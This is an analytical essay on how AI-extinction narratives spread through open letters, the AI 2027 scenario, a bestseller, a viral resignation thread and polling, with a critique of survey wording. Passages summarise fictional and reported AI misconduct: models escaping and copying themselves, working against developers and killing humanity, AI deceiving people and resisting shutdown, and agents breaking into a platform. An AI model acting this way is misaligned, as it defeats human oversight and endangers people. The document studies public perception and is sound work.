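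In 2023 the message began to come from people who built AI. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The letter asked about propaganda and job losses before it asked about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also called for shared safety protocols and better regulation.

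A week later Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little, and that the most likely result of building superhuman AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The next day a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about those words. The letter had requested a six-month pause, but eight days later the reporter was asking about the death of everyone on Earth and left out the protocols.

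On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a 22-word statement, which left the people and outlets repeating it much less to cut. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It doesn't specify how or when AI might cause extinction, or what policy to adopt, so people with very different fears could all sign it. But newspapers then had to explain for themselves how AI might kill everyone, and film plots were the most readily available explanation.

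### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, instead described the mechanism month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, led the team of five. Before publication, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. It expresses the speedup as a multiplier. A value of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

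| Date in the scenario | Newest model | Multiplier | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | AI does much of the coding |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Tests suggest it could survive and copy itself if it escaped |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 200,000 copies match 50,000 of the best coders working at 30 times human speed |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Most of the human researchers can no longer contribute usefully |

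In AI 2027, China steals an AI model called Agent-2 in February 2027, and the theft turns a commercial race into a military one. In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI. Later that year, its staff find evidence that a newer model is working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and builds systems that people can monitor, and a small committee ends up controlling superintelligence.

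AI 2027 describes recursive self-improvement far more carefully than Urban does, and it takes recalcitrance into account. In March 2027 of the scenario, an enormous AI workforce speeds up progress only fourfold, because experiments and computing power become bottlenecks. The tenfold speed-up in June applies only to algorithms. AI 2027 attributes half of ordinary progress to added computing power, which still grows at its usual rate, so overall progress is about five times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up would not last, according to the scenario, because the system would use up five to ten years of possible improvements within about five weeks.

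AI 2027 also acknowledged that the events of 2027 could easily unfold five times faster or slower. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but the authors' median dates, by which they thought there was an even chance of one existing, ranged from 2028 to 2030. The single most likely year was 2027 or 2028, depending on the author. The title used the most likely year rather than the median, so people who knew only the title got an earlier date than the authors' medians.

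The story lost more material as people copied it. Kokotajlo posted the first half on the forum LessWrong, and Manuel, who called it the best-researched scenario of its kind, reposted that version on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone who read only this copy saw neither ending. It also lacked the section on how OpenBrain planned to keep Agent-3 under control, because the formatting wouldn't transfer, not because anyone wanted to make the story bleaker.

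The scenario reached a wider public through podcasts and the *New York Times*, which covered it at publication. In July 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a video version of about half an hour, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, which has millions of views. Few of those viewers will have opened the scenario's supplementary forecasts. US vice president JD Vance also said he had read the scenario.

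### A bestseller and a documentary

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the plot details as invention and only the outcome as a prediction, much as one can predict that an ice cube will melt without knowing where each molecule will go.

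*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding. That condition leaves room for a safe machine built later with better knowledge, which is why Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt instead of despairing. The title omits the condition, so booksellers, interviewers and people on trains saw the claim without it. By choosing that title, Yudkowsky and Soares knowingly amplified the claim themselves.

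*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which premiered at the Sundance film festival in January 2026, took a gentler approach. In it, co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, puts his worries about his child's future to pessimists, optimists and the heads of AI companies. The film shows them disagreeing, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares forcefully argue one side. This may not reassure viewers, because Kasperson and colleagues argue that open disputes among experts tend to make the public doubt that anyone understands the hazard.

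### The Coxon thread

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, reached a far larger audience than any of these when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The phrase "self-improving superintelligence" is the only part of that statement that reflects Good's four steps. Coxon did not explain how the improvement would work or why it would be fast, and by 2026 his readers may not have needed an explanation.

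The first post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Earlier resignations carried much the same warning on the same platform but drew far fewer views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, put the views at 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and at roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

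The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and three AI policy accounts reposted it with comments within 15 minutes. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) suspected that Coxon had asked safety groups for help in advance, and considered this normal. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast happened to come out the same day. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours, and Coxon appeared on CNN.

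Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI act as its developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at over 10% "within the next decade". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as writing that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

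Reposts copied the thread exactly, so they relayed it more accurately than anyone in Jagiello and Hills's chains did. The changes came from articles about the thread, including *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns* (Comic Sands, 2026), on an entertainment site, and *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears* (Italiano, 2026), on the lifestyle site BroBible.

| Original | As relayed | What changed |
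|---|---|---|
| Coxon: the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Comic Sands: Coxon warns that it could | His report of other people's belief becomes his own forecast |
| Coxon had joined Anthropic in July 2026 | Italiano: "Top" researcher | The source gains rank |
| Coxon: "I am optimistic about the potential for coordination" | Comic Sands: "Is it already too late?" | Hope becomes doubt |
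| Hubinger: over 10% "within the next decade" | paddo's summary: over 10% "this decade" | The deadline moves from 2036 to about 2030 |
| Hubinger: "not clearly on track" | Stanciuc: "not on a path" to a plan | Uncertainty becomes a flat no |

Every change in the table makes the message more alarming or its source more impressive. The examples are not a random sample, and the longer articles were often more careful than their headlines. Paddo quoted Hubinger correctly further down, and Stanciuc warned readers that Coxon's argument was more specific than its summaries. But neither headline mentioned the sixth post, which bears most directly on policy. In that post, Coxon discussed agreements between laboratories and a possible temporary ban on improving AI.

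Paddo argues that this thread spread further than Leike's because of the replies. Once Hubinger and others at the companies had confirmed the account, people saw it as a disclosure rather than a personal claim, and those who had kept similar fears private felt free to voice them. The replies may explain part of the difference, but insiders had confirmed the danger before, when the heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had also signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

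A change in the audience explains more of the spread. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) argues that the message was old, but people had finally become frightened enough to believe it. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. On this view, the thread spread because the story had become plausible after OpenAI's models made mathematical breakthroughs and its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

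Kasperson and colleagues included this type of event, an official resigning for reasons of conscience, in their list of events likely to carry a strong signal. They thought the public would conclude that managers were hiding the risks. Coxon said this directly, writing that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and admit their fear in private.

### How much AI news is about extinction

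Researchers have to count articles to learn what ordinary coverage looks like, because famous cases are a poor guide to it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news from six regions about the negative impacts of AI by type of risk. In North America, 50.9% of the coverage dealt with societal risks, 32.9% with legal risks and rights, 14.1% with cognitive risks, 7.6% with unsafe content and 6.7% with existential risks. These figures add up to more than 100%, so one article could count under several headings. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of coverage on existential risks, at 9.0%.

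Those percentages leave out articles that mention no harm at all. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) semi-automatically searched articles for "frames", typical situations that certain words call up. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it, and the frame for warnings became up to three times as common. Multiplying 44.8% by 6.7% suggests that about 3% of AI news concerned existential risk. This is only a rough estimate because the two samples differ, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for extinction to count as a dominant theme.

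The frame count has its own weakness, because words as ordinary as "risk", "harm" and "safe" trigger the frames. A story about a data leak can therefore score the same as one about the end of the world. The researchers also noticed more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" with no explanation of what they were. Readers have to supply the meaning themselves, and those who know the runaway story may well draw on it.

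*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) calculated what share of each country's articles reported each category of AI risk in a list drawn up at MIT. The shares differed significantly between countries for every category except privacy and security.

Other studies suggest that AI news long featured more promotion than fear. In Britain in 2018, an industry product, initiative or announcement prompted nearly 60% of articles on AI, and 33% of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to Nieman Lab. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, which found that most coverage was positive and treated AI as an economic subject. But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to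 2023 as more critical in tone than earlier accounts assumed.

All of these counts predate September 2026, so they cover the news people read while the fear was building. The share of coverage about extinction was surely higher in the weeks after Coxon's thread.

### What a view is worth

The figures above don't show that the stories persuaded anyone. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, and one person can account for several views. If the average user saw Coxon's post four times, its 169 million views came from about 42 million people, many of whom scrolled past. A post that spreads beyond its usual audience also reaches many people who don't care about it. Only about one view in 1,000 of Coxon's post led to a repost, compared with about one in 200 for Sharma's much smaller thread, which had about 5,000 reposts in its first two days.

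Reposting doesn't prove agreement either, because people also share what they find absurd. The reader's change of mind about Urban's essay is evidence of persuasion, but only of one person, on a forum whose members already took the subject seriously.

Polls come closer to measuring belief, and they suggest that exposure alone is not enough to raise concern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives lived through the same three years of letters, books and viral posts, and Cruz, a conservative senator, was among those who sounded alarmed.

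The 1988 framework offers a reason to expect such a split. According to the framework, people test a warning against the opinions of friends, colleagues and political allies, and once a risk becomes part of a quarrel between groups, each side interprets new information in light of its position. If so, the total number of views matters less than who passes the story on within each group and what they say about it.

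## What surveys show people believe, and how question wording changes it

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether AI might end humanity, but rarely about the intelligence explosion that is supposed to cause this. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, published the poll that comes closest. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

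### A poll about the jump to superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the descriptions respondents read before they answered. "Expert-level AI" pursues complex goals on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best people at virtually all mental tasks, including designing better AI systems. The terms correspond roughly to AGI and ASI in Urban's scheme.

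Respondents also read that many AI researchers think expert-level AI could become superhuman "potentially within months or even weeks" because, as in Good's argument, expert-level systems could accelerate their own improvement. Even so, few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. The description pushed them towards expecting a fast takeoff, so their doubt is stronger evidence than the same answer to a neutral question would have been.

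According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The median expected dates are therefore about three years apart, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff.

Respondents still wanted strict rules. An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe had 64% support. On a separate question, also 64% said superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable or should never exist, and 30% chose "never". Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, while only 5% wanted either kind of AI "as quickly as possible". People can evidently support safety rules without believing in a takeoff lasting weeks.

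Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a 16-item quiz on what AI can already do, and compared the answers of high, moderate and low scorers.

| | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Expect superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| Call possible human extinction a good reason not to build it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Want it only after proof of safety, or never | 72% | 64% | 49% |
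| Want it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |

The quiz score partly measures the beliefs it is supposed to explain, so its link with worry does not by itself show that people worry more as they learn more about AI. The quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half of respondents got either item right, and anyone who had absorbed the story of runaway AI had an advantage on both.

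People who claimed to know a lot gave quite different answers. Among those who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI and 39% of low scorers on the quiz. Whether knowledge is associated with caution depends on whether the pollster tests people's knowledge or asks them to rate it themselves.

### Where American opinion stood in 2026

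In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

The Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked Americans a similar question in the autumn. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

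The Pew and AP-NORC polls can't reliably show whether concern about the pace of AI changed between February and October, because nobody knows how Pew's unsure respondents would have answered if they had felt obliged to choose. When those respondents are included, concern seems not to have changed, despite the Coxon thread and the summer's security incidents. But the AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody in that poll was unsure. If we count only the Pew respondents who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too quickly fell from 75% in the Pew poll to 65% in the AP-NORC poll.

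In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes one respondent, a truck driver from Minnesota, whose main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator* unprompted and added, "People relate to that."

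CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published ten days after Coxon resigned, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it.

However, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Those figures come from a month when rogue AI agents were often in the news.

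Americans as a whole also expected surprisingly little progress from AI in scientific research and software development, the tasks it must be good at for recursive self-improvement to work. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how AI compares with professionals at various tasks and how it would compare in ten years. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better, and 28% thought it would be better in ten years. For creating software, the figures were 34% and 37%.

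In the same survey, 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race. Some respondents may have hurried through the second grid by repeating their earlier answers. Even allowing for that, many people seem to have picked up how the intelligence explosion story ends but not how AI is supposed to reach that point.

Most people also doubted that the government could regulate AI the way they wanted. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to do so effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

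### Fear of extinction since 2023

To measure change, a pollster has to repeat a question in the same words. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. One exception is YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov asked it of 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and of a smaller sample that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov reports two for 2025.

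| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell after the burst of warnings in 2023 and then recovered. The share of respondents who were very concerned was 19% in April 2023 and 18% in spring 2026, after the release of a bestselling book, a documentary and *AI 2027*.

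The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is not good evidence that *AI 2027* changed public opinion, although the scenario was published between the two polls. The margin of error is about 4 points in each poll and nearly 6 for the difference between them, so the rise barely exceeds it. The popular video version did not appear until July, after both polls.

The surrounding questions also changed. In 2026 the question was thirtieth in YouGov's published list, after questions about deepfakes, surveillance, harmful weapons and conscious machines. People who have just considered ten other ways AI could go wrong may be more likely to worry about this one.

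Surveys from just before September 2026 show little change in general opinion about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares surveys from February–March and June–July, with mostly the same respondents. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%. Both changes are within the margin of error. But opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%.

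Polls reported after Coxon's resignation on 8 September found that many more people feared extinction. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) came out eight days later, and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported the same day that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll with a similar result. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

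YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure a rise in fear. YouGov asked about AI actually ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, and it is much easier to be concerned about a potential threat. Quinnipiac did repeat one earlier question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the 53% who said more harm was little changed from March. Fear of extinction may well have risen in September, but these polls can't show by how much.

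YouGov reported in September that concern had risen among liberals but not conservatives. This is firmer evidence because YouGov asked the same question each time, but the rise covers three years, so it can't isolate the effect of one month or one thread.

The share of people in Britain who named AI as a top threat to human survival also rose 10 points in 2023, according to YouGov (2023), which had tracked the question for six years. More recent British data concern the economy rather than survival. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and one in five expected it to create civil unrest. None of these polls covers China, so they can't show whether the public there shares American fears.

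### How one fear can score 9% or 73%

Surveys that ask different questions about AI and extinction have produced very different results. In April 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about extinction within 10 and 50 years. YouGov asked that same month how likely extinction was, without specifying a time frame. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News/YouGov survey from October 2025, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters.

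| Pollster and date | What respondents affirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
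| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Most of the swing in the table's figures for belief in extinction must come from differences in the questions and samples. In date order, the figures halve between October 2025 and June 2026 and then nearly triple by September. But when YouGov repeated the same question, its figure rose by only two points between June 2025 and the following spring.

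Deadlines explain part of the difference in results. Someone who expects disaster in 200 years can truthfully answer "likely" when the question has no deadline and "not at all likely" when the deadline is ten years. The answer scale also matters. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", which suited people who were mildly worried. Without that option, some of them would choose "somewhat likely".

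People can call a disaster "somewhat likely" without seriously expecting it. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion, 36% of a global inability to have children, and 62% of an act of God. Few people organize their lives around any of these, so the AI figure probably overstates how many Americans seriously expect to die that way.

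As Rethink Priorities pointed out, survey respondents who say they are "concerned" about an outcome may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72% answered a little or not at all. That figure may have risen since.

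There is some evidence that people understate how likely they think human extinction from AI is. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many Americans thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, because people who fear looking foolish may still be honest about what they think others believe. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who gave that answer for themselves. But the gap may only mean that people are bad at guessing what others believe.

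Naming AI may also increase the concern people report. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% for AI alone. Because AI is a technology, the broader question should have drawn at least as much concern. The gap is within the margin of error, but it may reflect that people associate AI with film plots in a way they don't associate "a technology".

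The way a survey describes AI can affect answers more than the name it uses. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. About two months later, a Rethink Priorities survey that didn't use that phrase found 48%. The phrase doesn't explain the whole difference, because the second survey's answer scale had more steps, which would have drawn some people away from the middle. Still, the phrase suggests a computer that could escape human control.

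The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement makes more than one claim, because it also ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed, then asked a new sample for their reasons. Among those who disagreed, 36% thought other problems were more important, and many objected to the comparison with nuclear war. Only 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Some people who disagreed may therefore support AI safety rules but dislike the comparison.

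### Pauses, bans and the alternatives on offer

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its paper *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports support for federal oversight in eight framings.

| Question | Support | Alternative or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
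| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

AIPI concludes that support survives changes in wording, which is broadly true. The eight versions differ in policy as well as wording, so the 19-point range reflects both. For example, a voter could sensibly want independent safety tests but not want national-security officials to run them.

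The top figure is also high partly because few people were likely to choose the alternative. The option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons or evade human control, while the option for no regulation left users responsible for any illegal activity.

AIPI's questions on data centres are a better test of wording because both versions proposed the same local ban. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative included safety, security and worker protections.

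The same thing happens with proposals to halt AI development:

| Pollster | Choices open to respondents | Share for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | 64% |
| AIPI, 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% |
| AIPI, 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% |

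Most Americans will accept a halt if the only alternative is no rules, but it is not the first choice for most of them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% chose slowing down. The 64% support for a pause that campaigners cite is accurate, but it would probably shrink in any debate that included a compromise.

Superhuman AI may be an exception. The Future of Life Institute offered respondents several ways of developing it, some quite permissive, and 64% still wanted proof of safety first or no superhuman AI at all. In AIPI's poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People seem much more willing to block AI that doesn't exist yet than to stop work on the kind they already use. Both figures come from organizations that work on AI safety policy, though, so it would be useful for a pollster with no stake in the matter to repeat the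 questions.

An earlier set of polls shows a smaller effect. After the pause letter of March 2023, YouGov asked about pausing some kinds of AI development in three different wordings and found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities found 51%. One of YouGov's versions said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas Rethink Priorities said "some" had and added that other leaders disagreed. Rethink Priorities suspected that its more neutral wording explained the gap. But YouGov's version with a short opposing statement still found 60% in favour, so the counterargument can't have been the whole reason. The two organizations also used different panels of respondents.

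### Agreement bias and sponsors

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, out of politeness, haste or lack of interest. If 10% of respondents do this and the rest divide evenly on an issue, 55% will agree with a statement and 55% will agree with its opposite. A pollster can detect the problem by giving each version to a random half of the sample, or reduce it by asking people to choose between the two positions.

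In the Future of Life Institute's poll, some people who worked in AI supported two contradictory approaches to its development. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in this group, yet 52% supported unrestricted development. Support for regulation must therefore have been at least 52% too, so at least 4% of the group supported both. The true overlap could be much larger. AI workers were presumably a small part of the sample, so this result is only suggestive.

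AIPI found the most support when it asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% agreed with a statement that combined two claims, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. None of the statements mentioned a downside, and a voter could agree to an off switch without considering who would control it.

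If the public were evenly divided, agreement bias could produce 82% agreement only if 64% of respondents agreed with every statement they were shown. That share is implausibly high, so the majority is real even if its size is inflated. The 64% support for an immediate pause is less certain, because agreement bias could produce it if 28% of respondents agreed with everything, which is a high share but not an absurd one.

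Even an honest sponsor affects how a survey is understood, because it chooses the topics, descriptions and headlines. The Future of Life Institute told its readers that human extinction was among the top reasons respondents gave for not developing advanced AI. For superhuman AI, 66% called extinction a good reason. But all six risks listed scored between 61% and 66%, with concentration of power one point behind extinction, so a sponsor worried about monopolies could have put that risk in the headline instead.

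AIPI's report contains a more obvious error. One chart's heading says that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but elsewhere in the report, Republican support is 61% for government-led standards and 49% for coordinating with other countries.

AIPI defends its methods by pointing to a 2023 exercise in which YouGov repeated some of AIPI's questions and got similar results. This is good evidence that AIPI's panel resembles YouGov's, but because YouGov used the same wording, it doesn't show whether the wording affected the answers.

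### What holds up across pollsters

The most reliable way to check whether a result comes from a survey's sponsor or wording is to see whether other surveys find it too. Support for more regulation clearly meets this test. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little and 8% said too much. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", wording that at least includes a drawback. In AIPI's eight questions, opposition to stricter oversight never exceeded 24%.

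At least some of these answers reflect opinions people already had. Annenberg checked how well people's answers in the spring predicted their answers in the summer. On AI's expected effect on the country, the correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 none. The correlation was 0.66 for how often people used AI, so opinions about its effect were nearly as steady as people's reports of their own behavior. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, which most people have had less occasion to think about.

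Other polls don't support AIPI's claim that "partisan differences are negligible." AIPI found Democrats and Republicans only five points apart on mandatory standards, 82% to 77%. Annenberg, which polled within days of AIPI, found a 22-point gap, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. Annenberg's respondents could answer that the government was doing about the right amount, and 31% of Republicans did. AIPI's forced choice had no such option, so people with that view could only choose the side of regulation. In the AP-NORC poll too, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

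Polls disagree about whether younger or older people worry more about AI. AIPI found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. In Annenberg's summer survey, however, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Pew and AP-NORC also found that young people were more worried. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that young adults' concern was still rising and that jobs were a particular worry.

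The surveys asked different questions, with AIPI asking people to weigh excitement against concern. AIPI also sampled only likely voters, drawn from volunteers on online panels, whereas Pew and Annenberg recruit at random. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Until the cause is known, a campaign based on AIPI's figures would aim reassurance at pensioners and warnings at students, while one based on Annenberg's would do the reverse.

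## What risk-communication theory predicts about frightening stories of AI

Polls record what people fear, but they can't explain why people act on some frightening messages and ignore others. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. Applying their theories to stories of an intelligence explosion therefore takes some guesswork, and some of the theories have far better evidence than others.

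### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on qualities such as newness and controllability. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences. Witte (1995) explains in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* that people dread a risk that seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in who bears it. An unfamiliar risk is new, hard to observe and slow to cause harm. Nuclear reactor accidents rank high on both, handguns only on dread, saccharin only on unfamiliarity, and bicycles on neither. Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

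A runaway AI would rank near the top on both dimensions because it would kill everyone, nobody could control it, and the decisive steps would happen out of sight inside computers. The theory predicts that people will want strict rules even if they doubt the story's details. The polls fit this prediction, since most Americans wanted strict rules although few expected a takeoff within weeks.

The two dimensions still describe average ratings well. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study, and *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) repeated it again with 382 people and 24 activities, including newer concerns such as fake news. Both dimensions reappeared in the averaged ratings, but individuals' ratings supported them only modestly. Dread can therefore explain why the public fears reactors more than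 bicycles, but it is less useful for predicting which people will fear AI.

Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey also found a very strong inverse relation between perceived benefit and perceived risk. Someone who finds a chatbot useful every day may rate AI as less dangerous for that reason alone, though the chatbot's usefulness is not evidence about whether a later system could escape control.

### Threat without a way out

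Dread can explain why people want something done, but not why many of them then do nothing. A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some of these appeals fail.

In Witte's model, a person who hears such a message first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there. If it seems serious, they judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen. Otherwise, they control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that somebody is manipulating them.

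The switch comes when perceived threat exceeds perceived efficacy, which Witte calls the critical point. Suppose a reader rates both out of 10 and puts efficacy at 5. Raising the perceived threat from 2 to 4 makes this reader more willing to act, but raising it to 8 makes them give up.

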